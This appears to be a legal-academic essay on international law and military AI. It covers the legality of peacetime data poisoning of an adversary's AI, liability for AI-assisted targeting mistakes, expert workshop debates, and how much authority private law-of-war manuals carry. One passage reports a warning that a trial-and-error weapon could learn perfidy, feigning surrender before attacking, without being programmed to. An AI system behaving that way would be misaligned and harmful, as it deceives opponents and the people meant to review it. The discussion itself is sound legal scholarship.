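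White thinks the main difficulty is in peacetime, when most poisoning would happen. IHL applies only once an armed conflict has begun, and harm during a later war does not bring the earlier act under it. White calls this a "structural gap". In Articles of War's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that American law on covert action could authorise such operations. Conti says planners should follow the principles of distinction, proportionality and necessity as a matter of policy, because those principles do not bind them outside armed conflict. American law can settle which official must approve an operation, but it cannot make the operation lawful under international law.

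White suggests that the principles of humanity in the Martens Clause might apply below the threshold of armed conflict and so restrain poisoning before a war. White accepts that the orthodox view confines the clause to war. Buchan, relying partly on American and British statements, regards the clause as an aid to interpreting IHL, not as a separate prohibition. Buchan has the stronger case on existing law, and White's suggestion would develop that law.

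The gap may also be narrower than White suggests, because some rules apply in peacetime. Most published positions hold that sovereignty is a rule that a cyber operation can violate. If they are right, secretly changing files on B's servers may well violate it, and in the African Union's view the unauthorised access alone does. The UN Charter's ban on force also applies in peacetime. If A had hidden a bomb with a two-year timer in B's factory, few lawyers would excuse A just because the countries were at peace when A hid it, and poisoning that A expects to kill people is not very different.

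The law has no specific rule for cases where A never touches B's computers. For example, A might publish misleading pictures on the open internet for B's engineers to collect. A has not entered B's territory or systems, and any injury may be years away or never happen. This is close to the case of the camera drone over the park, and a manual that stated a specific rule for it would be inventing one.

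### A strike that nobody intended

Suppose one of the five daily mistakes in the earlier example kills a family at home. The officer believed the target was a fighter, and the software's makers had tried to prevent such errors.

The state's position is fairly clear. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not anyone meant to break the law. If the headquarters could have checked for longer and did not, the state violated its duty to take precautions and owes reparation. If the officers had done everything feasible, the deaths might involve no violation. This is harsh for the relatives, but the result would be the same after an honest mistake in an attack without AI.

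Criminal liability requires a guilty state of mind. Yang describes two standards for this that international courts have used in war crimes cases. Under the stricter standard, the accused must at least have known that the result would almost certainly follow. Under the looser one, which the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied, it can be enough that the accused foresaw the harm as a possibility and accepted it. The officer who honestly believed the target was legitimate meets neither standard.

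The commander who imposed the one-minute limit is a harder case. Suppose the commander knew that about five approved targets a day were mistakes. Any one target had only about a one in nineteen chance of being a mistake, but over a month some civilians were almost certain to die. No international court appears to have decided whether knowing that civilians will die over many strikes counts as knowing that they will die in a particular one. Under the looser standard, the commander would be much more likely to be convicted.

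The Singapore speakers offered different remedies. Mun-eon Park pointed out that a person who foresees unlawful harm and goes ahead may already be liable. However, in Park's view, command responsibility, the rule that punishes superiors for failing to prevent or punish crimes, assumes human subordinates. Park suggested clearer standards for commanders, and insurance and compensation for victims where a prosecution would fail. Drexx Laggui thought investigators could still trace responsibility through the people who bought, tested and deployed a system, by examining its training data and logs.

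Fan Yang, who had set out the mental element in the 2025 paper, proposed in Singapore assessing people and machines together as a "hybrid" agent. This may accurately describe how a bad decision comes about, but a court cannot punish a hybrid, and the UN delegates have insisted that responsibility stays with people. Laggui's approach needs no change in the law, so it is the one a restatement can use.

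The question also applies to suppliers. *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), a background paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), addresses common questions about how IHL applies to companies. The Oslo experts had already included the people who prepare a weapon's software among those who may be held responsible for their part.

The law does have an answer to this problem, which lawyers often call a "responsibility gap". A person without the necessary intent or knowledge has not committed the crime. The manual can state the rules for states and individuals and explain how investigators might apply them to AI. A lower standard of guilt, or a form of command responsibility for machines, would be new law. So would Park's compensation scheme, although it would resemble the civil liability that American lawyers are working on, which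 does not require a guilty mind.

### Disagreement at the Singapore workshop

The workshop's report describes a "central tension" over whether existing law is sufficient. The law professor Zhixiong Huang argued that it is not and called for a binding treaty on military AI, because current law leaves too much uncertain about machines that make targeting decisions and about who is liable when they cause unlawful harm. Huang also admitted that divisions among states, especially the major military powers, make a treaty difficult. The title of an Articles of War post from the workshop similarly calls a new treaty on military AI legally necessary but unlikely in practice.

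Paul Lie, a lawyer at Singapore's defence ministry who spoke in a personal capacity, thought that IHL remains the right framework and that the hard part is applying it. The answers to the four questions above support Lie on checking targets, where the rule is adequate but armies have yet to show how they follow it. They support Huang on at least part of the question of peacetime poisoning. The law on individual guilt is fairly clear, and the argument for a treaty depends on wanting a different result.

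Some other speakers asked for changes that the law may not need. Dora Velenczei warned that a weapon that learns by trial and error could discover perfidy without being programmed to, for example by pretending to surrender before it attacks. She thought existing principles could not detect this and proposed a special review. The ban on perfidy already forbids armies to use such a tactic, so the manual can restate it, but there is no reliable test for the behaviour. Vicko Taniady argued that the law should treat severe mental suffering as equivalent to physical injury, which the Tallinn experts had already accepted when they defined a cyber attack.

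Sze Hong Lam asked whether engineers could build AI that follows treaties directly. Lam concluded that this may work where rules are clear and stable, but that the law of war has too many ambiguities and competing interpretations. For example, a programmer cannot encode the duty to do "everything feasible" to verify targets while lawyers disagree about what it requires.

The drafters cannot adopt Huang's call as a rule without abandoning their method, but they can report it in the commentary, and Watts's promise to record reasonable views suggests they should. Reporting it would matter to readers outside the project because the United States has opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and an American officer could cite a West Point manual with an answer to every question as proof that no treaty is necessary.

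The organisers in Singapore have also published selected papers in a special issue, announced in the Centre for International Law's *New Special Issue Published* (2026). They propose a separate declaration on AI and international law. If that declaration includes their proposals for improving the law, the manual will have less reason to include them.

### AI dangers outside war

Restating the law is much harder for AI dangers outside armed conflict, such as thieves copying a company's general-purpose model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The manual's workshop on chemical and biological materials covered a related subject, but the project is about warfare.

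The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention obliges its parties to prevent anyone on their territory from developing biological weapons. Training a general AI model is not the same as developing a weapon, even if someone later misuses the model. No worldwide treaty requires a company to test a model for hazardous abilities, get permission before training it, or protect it from theft. Some countries have their own rules, and civil courts may award damages afterwards, but national law does not bind other states.

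The best general candidate is due diligence, the duty of a state to take reasonable care that activities under its control do not harm others. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2023) examines how such duties apply to the use of AI, which gives an expert group a starting point. If a government learned that criminals were using a model on its territory to prepare an attack abroad and did nothing, it would have a weak defence. It is far less clear that the government had to stop the company from training the model before anyone had planned a crime. Britain and the United States do not accept a binding duty of this kind even for cyber operations, where states have discussed it for years.

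Customary law is unlikely to fill the gap soon. Simon Chesterman told the Singapore workshop that governments and institutions have produced a "golden age" of discussion about governing AI, with many frameworks and little enforcement. He found little appetite among states for a strong global regulator and thought those with the most influence over the technology often have the least incentive to accept limits. Experts could still write that every state must license the training of dangerous models. That might be a good idea, but they would be proposing a new rule, not restating existing law.

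## Whether expert groups may say what the law is

No government appointed the West Point, San Remo, Harvard or Tallinn groups to speak for international law. Yet air forces train with their books and foreign ministries copy their sentences. Scholars have argued for more than a decade about whether such groups provide a useful service to states or make law without them.

### The defence

Michael Schmitt and Arne Willy Dahl, who managed the Oslo project, defend the manuals on similar grounds. They argue that a manual only helps to identify the law, because the statute of the International Court of Justice treats scholarship as a subsidiary means of doing so. If qualified people from many countries reach the same answer, their agreement carries more weight than one professor's opinion. States remain free to disagree, as Britain did about sovereignty.

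The first point is correct, and the Court's practice reflects it. In *Third report on subsidiary means for the determination of rules*, Jalloh (2025), who leads the International Law Commission's work on the subject, cites a study that found the Court had cited scholars on only seven occasions in about seventy years. He adds that the judges consult scholars more than they cite them, and that governments quote scholars freely in their pleadings, so the count understates scholars' influence.

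Jalloh also describes nine cases in which international courts and tribunals drew on the work of a private expert group, in every case the Institute of International Law, a learned society founded in 1873. In 1999 the Court referred to the Institute's 1887 text on river boundaries in a dispute between Botswana and Namibia. In 1903 the umpire in a Dutch claim against Venezuela, over damage near the site of a military attack, consulted the Institute's manual, presumably the one from Oxford. Jalloh names the San Remo, Harvard and Tallinn manuals as recent examples of private work, but none appears in his nine cases.

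A better example of the argument from agreement comes from refugee law. In 1999 a New Zealand appeals authority adopted guidelines written at the University of Michigan, reasoning that nobody could lightly ignore the "collective wisdom" of a distinguished group. Agreement among experts is good evidence, but only if they reached their views more or less independently, and the same lawyers have worked on manual after manual.

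### Three critics

In *Expertise, Uncertainty, and International Law* (2013), a study of the first Tallinn Manual, Oliver Kessler and Wouter Werner argue that experts gain power by managing uncertainty. When a new kind of weapon appears, nobody is sure which existing rules apply to it, and whoever sorts the legal questions into settled, open and irrelevant ones has decided much before anyone adopts a rule.

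The fact that manuals do not bind does not settle whether expert groups may say what the law is, because experts can have influence without stating any law. The Tallinn Manual lists eight factors for judging whether a cyber operation is a use of force, but offers them only as a prediction of how states would react. An official briefing a minister after a week without card payments will probably still work through the eight factors, because there is no other list, and the advice will then leave out whatever the factors miss.

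The objection is a weaker argument against having manuals at all. If a group that publishes its work doesn't sort the questions, government lawyers will do so in classified memoranda that outsiders cannot criticise.

In *Restating the Law "As It Is"* (2013), Lianne Boer challenges the claim that experts can simply restate existing law. Any such restatement describes the law on a particular date, which the experts behind Tallinn Manual 2.0 acknowledged by giving theirs as June 2016. The date matters little for a rule on shipwrecked sailors, but a great deal for cyber operations. The manual reports that most of its experts did not regard data as an object. A legal adviser reading it today would not learn that most of the states that have since addressed the question disagree, and would be wrong to rely on the experts' view now even though it may have been right in 2016.

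Anton Petrov is the bluntest of the three. In *Expert Laws of War* (2020), he calls the general acceptance of expert manuals "largely unjustified". He warns military lawyers against relying on private texts as statements of the law, and thinks the success of these projects should concern everyone.

How far Petrov is right depends on who accepts the rules. When Denmark's defence ministry cites the Harvard manual for a rule in its own military manual, it takes responsibility for that rule, and the experts' credentials hardly matter. A pilot who leaves a four-day course believing that all 175 rules are binding has accepted them on trust. Petrov's charge fits pilots much better than ministries, and there are many more pilots.

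Critics also doubt that states stay free to disagree. Disagreeing takes staff, and most UN members have published no position of their own on cyber operations. In a UN debate, Portugal warned of a risk that "certain views on, and interpretations of, international law would be universalized". In principle, silence should not count against these states. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on customary law, a state's failure to react is evidence of its legal view only if the circumstances called for a reaction, and a private book does not obviously call for one. In practice, however, a rule begins to look settled when nobody has contradicted it for ten years.

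Lassa Oppenheim, a leading international lawyer of the time, wrote in 1908 that scholars had been forced "to take the place of the judges" because there were no international courts to define the rules. This is still roughly true of cyber operations and military AI. Experts therefore have the most influence where readers have the fewest court rulings and government statements to check them against.

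### Who writes the manuals

Critics often complain that a small, mostly Western circle with military connections writes most of the manuals. The table provides a test of this for five of them. In the table, "the West" means Europe (apart from Belarus and Russia), North America, Australia and Israel.

| Manual | Experts | From outside the West |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn (2013) | About 20 | None |
| Tallinn 2.0 (2017) | 19 | 4, from Belarus, China, Japan and Thailand |
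| Oslo (2020) | 15 | None among those listed with an institution |
| McGill (2022) | 20 core legal experts | At least 4, from China and Russia |
| Newport (2023) | 9 | 3, two from Japan and one from India |

That makes at least 11 out of about 83, or roughly one in eight. The two Tallinn groups, the Oslo group and the Newport group had no members from African or Latin American institutions.

The same few experts have also worked on many of the manuals. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg worked on the San Remo, Harvard, Oslo and Newport manuals and on both Tallinn editions. Schmitt worked on the 2006 manual on civil wars, the Harvard manual, both Tallinn editions and the Woomera project, and now directs the West Point manual with Sean Watts, who was in both Tallinn groups. Yoram Dinstein helped lead the civil war manual and led the Harvard and Oslo manuals. William Boothby was in the Harvard, Oslo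 and first Tallinn groups.

These overlaps weaken the argument from agreement. If the Harvard and Oslo manuals contain the same rule, they are not two independent pieces of evidence for it. But serving on several groups does not make members think alike. Heintschel von Heinegg, who served on the most, became one of the chief critics of the San Remo Manual, the first one he worked on.

The military connection is the easiest part of the charge to prove. Schmitt and Boothby are retired air force officers, and at least seven of the nine Newport authors had served in a navy or taught at a military college. A NATO-accredited centre, the US Naval War College and the Norwegian defence ministry have all sponsored manuals. There are good reasons to involve military lawyers, who know what commanders can do and have seen practice that governments keep secret. But they are used to asking what an operation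 may lawfully include, while a lawyer for a hospital or an aid agency would often start with a different question.

It is harder to say whether the groups' membership has changed the content of their work. The best evidence concerns the word "attack" in cyber operations, which most of the all-Western first Tallinn group read fairly narrowly. All six states that Biggio and Kastelic class as restrictive are Western, while those leaning towards a broader reading include Colombia, Costa Rica, Japan and Pakistan. A group with members from such countries might well have had a different majority. However, France and Germany also favour the broader reading, so the division is not simply between the West and everyone else. Experts from this circle do not always favour armed forces either, since the San Remo group restricted blockades further than the naval powers had wanted.

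More foreign members may not solve the problem. The Court's record is worse than the manuals', since the ten scholars it cites most are all men from Western states. Zammit Borda, Mandelbaum and Pelliconi (2026), in *The ILC study on teachings as subsidiary means*, doubt that geographical balance is the right solution, because a scholar has no mandate to represent a country and succeeds only by persuading people. They would rather have judges engage with different ways of reasoning about law than count nationalities. Tallinn 2.0 supports their view in one respect, since a Chinese professor took part and the Chinese government still objected to the whole approach. Counting nationalities is still useful as a warning, because a group whose members all trained in similar institutions is unlikely to notice an assumption they share.

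### When a sponsor publishes without agreement

Manual writers usually avoid a public split by adopting general rules and putting their disagreements in the commentary. The ICRC took a different approach in its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009).

The Guidance concerns the rule in Additional Protocol I that protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The Protocol does not define direct participation. A man who fires a rocket is clearly taking part, but it is less clear whether he may be attacked the next morning while he is working in his field.

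Between 2003 and 2008 the ICRC and the Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, held five meetings with some 40 to 50 military, government, academic and humanitarian experts. Nils Melzer, then an ICRC lawyer, wrote the text. It sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to cause harm that reaches a certain threshold, the harm must follow directly from the act, and the act must be specifically designed to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other. The last condition concerns the purpose of the act, not what the person has in mind. Members of an armed group who have a "continuous combat function" may be attacked at any time. Someone who fights only occasionally, such as a farmer who returns to his field, regains protection from attack between acts.

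Several participants thought this gave part-time fighters an unfair advantage. They objected even more strongly to the ninth section, on how much force an army may use against a lawful target. Suppose an unarmed civilian is directing enemy air strikes by telephone from a restaurant in a town that the army firmly controls. According to the Guidance, soldiers should not kill the civilian if they could plainly make an arrest without added risk. The critics replied that the law of war had never required soldiers to try capture first.

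The experts could not agree, and a number of them asked the ICRC to remove their names so that nobody would mistake their attendance for approval. The ICRC then published the text as its own view and listed no participants. It also released reports of the meetings, which show what the experts disagreed about.

Hays Parks, a Pentagon lawyer who had taken part, attacked the ninth section in a 2010 article subtitled *No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect*. Schmitt, Boothby and the Canadian military lawyer Kenneth Watkin also published criticisms. In its 2015 manual, the US Defense Department said it had not accepted significant parts of the Guidance as customary law. German federal prosecutors nevertheless used its idea of a continuous combat function in 2013, when they closed an investigation into an American drone strike that had killed a German citizen in Pakistan.

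Publishing without consensus let the ICRC give a clear answer, which a consensus text would not have done, but it turned well-informed participants into opponents whom governments could quote. Few private groups could withstand that opposition. The ICRC has a recognised role under the Geneva Conventions, so its view carries some weight without the experts' endorsement, whereas a university project that lost its experts would have little authority left.

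Melzer, Schmitt, Boothby and Watkin were all members of the first Tallinn group, which addressed the same rule. The group broadly accepted the ICRC's three conditions and recorded its disagreement about the rest. In one of its examples, a hacker launches seven attacks on an enemy's command system in a month. Some experts thought the hacker could be targeted only during each attack, and others thought this was allowed throughout the month. An officer would get no answer from this but would learn that specialists disagree, which the Guidance alone does not show.

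### The International Law Commission's criteria

The critics and defenders mostly argue about manuals in general. The International Law Commission has drafted criteria for judging them one at a time.

Six criteria apply to all subsidiary means, including court decisions. A lawyer should consider how representative the material is, how good its reasoning is, how expert its makers are, how far they agreed, how states and others have received it, and whether anyone gave the body a mandate. For expert bodies, the Commission adds the work's character, normative value, method and continuing relevance, the share of members competent in international law, and how and on what basis the organisers selected them.

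Jalloh had proposed separate provisions for private groups and for bodies that states create. The International Law Commission recorded in May 2025 that the drafting committee merged them because the two would be hard to distinguish in practice and the rigour of the work mattered more than who had set up the body. The merged provision covers experts who serve in a personal capacity and excludes bodies of government representatives. The committee meant it to include the ICRC, learned societies and academic institutions, so it should also cover the groups that wrote the manuals.

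An earlier draft of the criterion on method referred to "care and objectivity". The committee chose "methodology" instead because it thought that judging objectivity would be too subjective. The split between the two space manuals suggests that this was a wise choice. Schmitt says that some members found others insufficiently objective. Outsiders cannot check whether those members were right, but they can check whether a group published its reasons.

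Under the criterion on continuing relevance, lawyers should take later developments into account, which answers Boer's point about dates. The committee left that wording out of the provision on individual scholars because it feared discouraging the use of old but authoritative books.

Some members wanted lawyers also to consider how far a work seeks to state existing law. Others replied that not every expert body tries to do so, and the committee left the point for the commentary. For manuals, this question would have mattered more than anything on the list. It is the first thing to ask about a restatement, because a proposal for new law does not state existing law, however brilliant, representative and unanimous it is.

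Under the draft, "teachings", the statute's word for scholarship, "are" a subsidiary means, while the works of expert bodies "may serve" as one. Jalloh had classed the work of private groups as teachings, but the text, read literally, now gives one professor's textbook a slightly firmer status than a manual by twenty professors. The difference is unlikely to decide a case, but the Commission could usefully remove it.

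#### Where the draft stands

The Commission adopted the thirteen conclusions on first reading on 27 April 2026 and worked through the commentaries between 21 and 23 July, according to the International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026). It had hoped to finish a year earlier, but a shortened session left no time to translate and consider the commentaries. Governments normally have about a year to comment. Jalloh had planned the second reading for 2027, assuming the first would take place in 2025, so 2028 now seems likely. The criteria could change before then, and even the final version will be guidance, not binding law.

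Governments have said very little about private expert groups. When 81 states discussed the topic in the General Assembly's legal committee in 2024, the Commission had not yet drafted anything on such groups. The states' comments on related questions suggest caution. Singapore warned against an "undue expansion" of the materials that count. The United States insisted that subsidiary means should not fill gaps in the law. Egypt feared that one paragraph could make the people who apply such materials "just as empowered as States" to interpret treaties and identify custom, a reading that Jalloh rejected.

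On the other side, Slovenia had told the same committee in 2023 that teachings play "a vital role" in identifying customary and treaty rules. None of this is a position on manuals, and the written comments on the 2026 text will be the first real test of states' views on them.

### Two manuals under the criteria

The first Tallinn group's rules on war and the McGill Manual on space have nearly opposite strengths.

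| Criterion | Tallinn rules on war | McGill Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Weak: all the authors worked in Europe, North America or Australia | Better: the core experts included Chinese and Russian specialists |
| Reasoning | Published in a long commentary | Not published |
| Expertise | High | High |
| Agreement | Unanimous on the rules, with divisions recorded underneath | Consensus on the rules, with three subjects left out |
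| Reception by states | Wide, and partly critical | Meetings and questions, but no known adoption of a rule |
| Mandate from states | None | None |
| Continuing relevance | Many states have published their views since | Rules date from 2022 |

The Commission does not rank the criteria, so they do not produce an overall score. On balance, the Tallinn rules deserve more weight than McGill's, mainly because readers can follow the reasoning and reject it. McGill's broader membership ought to be an advantage, but without a commentary readers cannot see what the Chinese and Russian experts argued or what they gave up to reach agreement. A mixed group that publishes only its conclusions offers little of the diversity of reasoning that Zammit Borda and colleagues want.

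States' reactions have also partly made up for the narrow membership of the Tallinn expert group. Japan, Pakistan and Costa Rica have published their own readings of "attack", which a lawyer can compare with the experts' text, so it matters less that no one from these countries helped to write it. States have not responded to the McGill rules in this way.

The criteria work better for single rules than for whole books. Every NATO member's position that Kasper and Veersalu surveyed supports the Tallinn experts' unanimous definition of a cyber attack. The majority's replacement-parts test for lost function has much less support from experts or states. Both statements appear under the same rule, but a court that gave them equal weight would be misusing both the manual and the criteria.

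Reception by states is the most telling criterion, but it is unavailable when a manual is most useful. Once most governments have publicly accepted a rule, a lawyer can cite them and hardly needs the experts. Before governments have stated their positions, the lawyer must judge a manual by its reasoning, method and authors. The West Point manual will probably appear during such a period.

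## Why some manuals were used and others ignored

States have received the manuals very differently. The table compares eight of them, and its last column covers only what governments have made public.

| Manual | Gap it addressed | Rival text | Governments' part in the drafting | How the experts handled disagreement | Training afterwards | Known uptake by governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
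| San Remo (1994) | Naval treaties mostly from 1907 | None until 2023 | About two-thirds of participants were officials | Discussed in a separate Explanation | No dedicated programme known | Wide: Britain, Canada and others copied rules into their manuals |
| Harvard (2009) | No code of air warfare since the unratified 1923 rules | None | About 25 states discussed a draft | Majority view in the rule, dissent in the commentary | Sixteen courses and a Swiss handbook | Some: the Danish manual cites it |
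| Tallinn (2013) | Cyber operations in war | None | Little | Majorities and minorities in the commentary | Little known before 2017 | A standard reference, but few official views |
| Tallinn 2.0 (2017) | Cyber operations in peacetime | None | More than 50 states at consultations | As in 2013 | Week-long courses worldwide | Wide: many positions use its tests, some reject them |
| Oslo (2020) | Topics that Harvard had left out | No manual, but UN talks on autonomous weapons | Consulted after the experts had agreed the rules | Partly recorded in the commentary | None known | None known on autonomy |
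| McGill (2022) | Military uses of space in peacetime | Woomera | Officials observed meetings | Three subjects left out, no commentary published | None known | Meetings and questions only |
| Newport (2023) | Parts of San Remo that its authors thought outdated | San Remo | No consultation known | Open argument with San Remo | None known | None known yet |
| Woomera (2024) | Military space operations in peace and war | McGill | 24 states commented on a draft | Unsettled points left open | None known | None known yet |

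Michael Schmitt, writing for the Lieber Institute, gives five reasons for the Tallinn Manuals' influence. The experts began in 2009, when governments urgently wanted answers and almost nobody had published any. They set out every reasonable view in the commentary, so governments seldom felt constrained. Officials commented on drafts at the Dutch consultations. The organisers recruited experts from different backgrounds and had scores of outsiders review the text. They also trained officials afterwards. Schmitt directed the project, so he knows it better than any outsider, but he is also explaining his own success. Apart from timing, which he puts first, all his reasons are things the organisers did well.

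### Testing the five reasons

Timing is the explanation that fits the cases best. The Tallinn Manual followed cyber operations that disrupted Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008, which governments were struggling to classify. The San Remo Manual also had no rival, and the 1986 Red Cross and Red Crescent conference had publicly asked for the law to be clarified. The Harvard manual had no rival either, but it didn't follow a comparable crisis, and it did moderately well. When the Oslo experts first met in December 2015, governments had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since the previous year, so delegates already had a forum and were responding to one another's papers. In space law, treaties already existed, and two groups published manuals within about two years of each other.

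Pues and Geiß (2021), in *International manuals in international humanitarian law*, are less sure that a new field is an advantage. They think experts can claim authority more easily in an old field such as naval warfare, because few people have enough experience of cyberspace or outer space. The record supports both views. The Tallinn Manuals are better known than the San Remo Manual, but governments have copied San Remo's paragraphs into their own manuals as rules and often dispute Tallinn's.

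Microsoft's norms, which are not in the table, show that good timing was not enough. In December 2014, between the two Tallinn editions, the company proposed six "norms" for governments' conduct online. One was that governments should report software flaws to the makers and not stockpile or exploit them. In 2017 Microsoft asked states to turn the norms into a "Digital Geneva Convention", but governments have not adopted such a convention. Mačák, in *From Cyber Norms to Cyber Rules*, notes that Microsoft's norms were broad suggestions, which each government would have had to develop into a policy, whereas the Tallinn experts presented their rules as law that already bound everyone. Pues and Geiß suspect that the label of existing law is itself attractive, because governments tend to resist private groups that openly propose new rules. It probably also mattered that a software company had an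 obvious interest in the norm about flaws.

The commentary made the Tallinn Manuals easier to cite, and the lack of one may have hurt the McGill manual. But San Remo's Explanation is much less systematic, and Britain and Canada still adopted the rules. The Harvard manual recorded disagreements carefully and had less success. Schmitt says that states could usually find support for their own position in the Tallinn commentary, even if only a minority of the experts had held it. If so, a citation may show that the book was convenient, but not that it changed anyone's opinion.

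Consultation with governments does not explain well why some manuals were used and others ignored. Governments had little to do with the first Tallinn Manual, which Mačák says quickly became a standard reference. Woomera's editors consulted 24 states, and their manual has no known uptake so far, though it is only two years old. Informal contact may matter more than formal meetings. *Going for a test drive* (Lijnzaad 2022) describes how officials who join expert groups in a personal capacity can keep their governments informed of the work. Lijnzaad was legal adviser to the Dutch foreign ministry from 2006 to 2017, when it hosted the Tallinn consultations. Most of the San Remo participants were officials of this kind, and after years of arguing over the text they were well placed to recommend it at home.

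Diversity among the experts is the weakest of the five explanations. The first Tallinn group was entirely Western, yet its manual was used. McGill's group included Chinese and Russian specialists, but its manual has no known uptake. Peer review does not explain the difference either, since Woomera had 17 reviewers and Newport had eight. Emily Crawford of the University of Sydney, in the Lieber Institute's *Non-Binding Norms in the Law of Armed Conflict*, concludes that such texts work best when their makers pay attention to who takes part. That may be true of their reception outside the West, but this comparison cannot test it because most of the documents known to cite the manuals come from Western governments.

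Training probably helped Tallinn 2.0, because the students were officials who could later write their governments' positions. The Harvard courses and handbook were aimed at the armed forces, which may be why the evidence for that manual's use comes mostly from training and operations rather than foreign ministries. San Remo became influential without any comparable programme, although a lecturer at Norway's naval academy has said that cadets there train on it. Influence may also lead to training, since governments pay for courses on manuals they already value. Switzerland, for example, was the Harvard manual's main donor before it funded the courses.

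### Causes missing from the list

Schmitt's five reasons leave out how hard it is to make treaties. Lijnzaad explains why the main ones are hard to amend. The 1949 Geneva Conventions contain no amendment procedure. Under the 1977 Protocols, a state sends its proposal to Switzerland, which consults all the parties and the ICRC on whether to hold a conference. Each state must then accept any amendment for itself, so parties may have different obligations for a time. Governments also fear that reopening the texts would let others weaken the protection of civilians. By contrast, conventions on shipping safety often have technical annexes that states can update more quickly.

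These obstacles help explain why experts write manuals, but not why governments used the San Remo Manual and apparently ignored the Oslo Manual, since both groups of experts faced the same obstacles and worked on the same body of law.

A shortage of government lawyers could explain more. Schmitt mentions in the same article that most legal advisers cover several subjects and have little time to master one. *A Compendium of Good Practices* (2024), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reports on a closed workshop with 19 of the 29 states that had by then published positions on cyber operations. It names limited awareness and scarce resources among the possible reasons why so few states had published one, and some states had told the UN the same. With too few lawyers, a government depends more on other people's research but is also less able to publish anything. Citation counts,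 already a poor measure of influence, will therefore tend to miss the small ministries that rely on manuals most.

Ease of use matters too, especially to officers who have to decide quickly. Lijnzaad thinks that clear wording in a convenient format helps a rule to "slip into" customary law, because people apply the text at hand. Every manual in the table except Newport has numbered rules, so format alone explains little of the difference in use. The specificity of the rules explains more. San Remo's paragraph 102 sets out what an admiral should weigh before declaring a blockade, and two governments adopted it almost word for word. McGill's rule on approaching other satellites requires operators to follow international law, which gives them little new guidance.

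Whether a manual was free does not predict whether it was used. Anyone can download the Oslo Manual, while Tallinn Manual 2.0 is a Cambridge University Press book that most readers have to buy or borrow. Price may still matter to a poor ministry, but there is no good evidence on this.

The sponsor's standing explains the two main successes fairly well. An ICRC lawyer coordinated the San Remo drafting, and a Red Cross and Red Crescent conference attended by governments then recommended the result. The CCDCOE, which sponsored Tallinn, has kept working on the subject. It helped lead the project behind the Exeter Centre for International Law's handbook on writing national positions, along with the Estonian and Japanese foreign ministries. It also helps maintain the CyberLaw Toolkit, a public database that the survey of NATO allies' positions drew on, according to ComplexDiscovery. The centre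 thus helps governments write the documents lawyers use to measure the manual's success. That support is useful, but it makes it harder to tell how far the manual would have spread without it. The centre's link to NATO also gave China and Russia an easy reason to distrust the first edition.

Governments can choose between rival manuals, and Pues and Geiß warn that small differences between them can blur the rule they all restate. But San Remo had almost thirty years without a rival, and no evidence yet shows that a government has abandoned it for Newport. Having two manuals may have held back both space projects, or space lawyers may have had fewer urgent questions to answer.

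### Four kinds of influence

In *Lex Lata Comes with a Date*, Boer grants only that asking whether states use the Tallinn Manual makes sense "at first sight". One difficulty is that a manual can influence governments in different ways. It can set the questions they discuss, supply vocabulary, change their stated views or change what they do. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

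There is good evidence that manuals influence which legal questions governments address, at least when the questions are narrow. Schmitt credits the first Tallinn group with drawing attention to the meaning of "attack" in cyberspace and to whether data is an "object", and governments now publish answers to both. The broader agenda has another source. Of the 30 positions that UNIDIR examined in March 2024, 28 discussed sovereignty, 27 humanitarian law and 24 due diligence, topics that closely follow a list from UN discussions. Most of the states at the workshop had looked for ideas in those discussions, in regional texts and in other governments' positions. Some had also used background materials, including academic projects. Governments can also leave a question unanswered after it has been raised. The Pentagon's 2015 law of war manual has a chapter on cyber operations, but Mačák found that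 it avoided virtually all the unsettled issues, including the rules on targeting.

The evidence on vocabulary is the strongest, because copied wording can be traced. Several European governments repeat the Tallinn experts' tests for a breach of sovereignty, and Canada's manual repeats San Remo on blockade. But the wording sometimes predates the manual. In a 2012 speech, Harold Koh, then the US State Department's legal adviser, referred to the factors for identifying a use of force that Schmitt had published in 1999. The first Tallinn Manual came out in 2013.

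Showing that a manual changed a government's stated view requires knowing its earlier view. Most governments had no recorded view on cyber operations, so copied wording can show at most that a manual helped a government form its first opinion. Lijnzaad compares governments to car buyers on a test drive. They can try out a rule without obligation, adopt it if it suits them, and otherwise point out that private experts cannot make law. A government that adopts a rule may therefore have wanted it already. Members of a project begun in 2023 report, in a text on the Council of Europe's website, that the number of published positions rose clearly from about 2018 or 2019, soon after Tallinn 2.0 appeared. But governments were also under other pressure to publish. In April 2017 the G7 governments asked states to explain their views publicly, and UN groups kept repeating the request.

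The evidence is weakest on whether manuals change conduct. For the Harvard Manual, it consists of one officer's remark about Libya. Efrony and Shany studied eleven cyber incidents and found little sign that the victim states were relying on the Tallinn rules. Israel's commission applied the San Remo Manual only after the blockade it was examining was in place. A record of a commander changing an operation after a lawyer cited a manual would be better evidence, but armed forces rarely publish legal advice.

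### The limits of eight cases

Little research on the spread of non-binding texts deals directly with expert manuals. Mačák offers two historical comparisons. In the 1960s and 1970s, governments recommended many non-binding measures to conserve Antarctica's resources. Many governments put some of these measures into national law, and a binding protocol on the Antarctic environment was adopted in 1991. Nuclear safety followed a similar course. For about three decades after the first nuclear power plant opened in 1954, governments relied on non-binding standards, mostly from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Conventions in the 1980s and 1990s then made many of those standards compulsory.

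In both cases, though, the non-binding texts came from governments or from an agency that governments had set up. Lijnzaad knows of no recent expert manual that became a treaty, and suspects that a satisfactory manual makes negotiations seem less urgent. The Hague regulations did draw on the Oxford Manual of 1880, but governments were willing to negotiate at the time.

Eight manuals are also too few to separate the effects of about a dozen possible causes, especially when several were present at once, as with Tallinn 2.0. The cases are not independent either, since one man directed both Tallinn editions and the Oslo project grew out of the Harvard courses. The manuals also differ in age. Britain's manual came out ten years after San Remo, so it is too early to call Woomera a failure. The Oslo Manual, at six years old, has had a fairer chance to be used.

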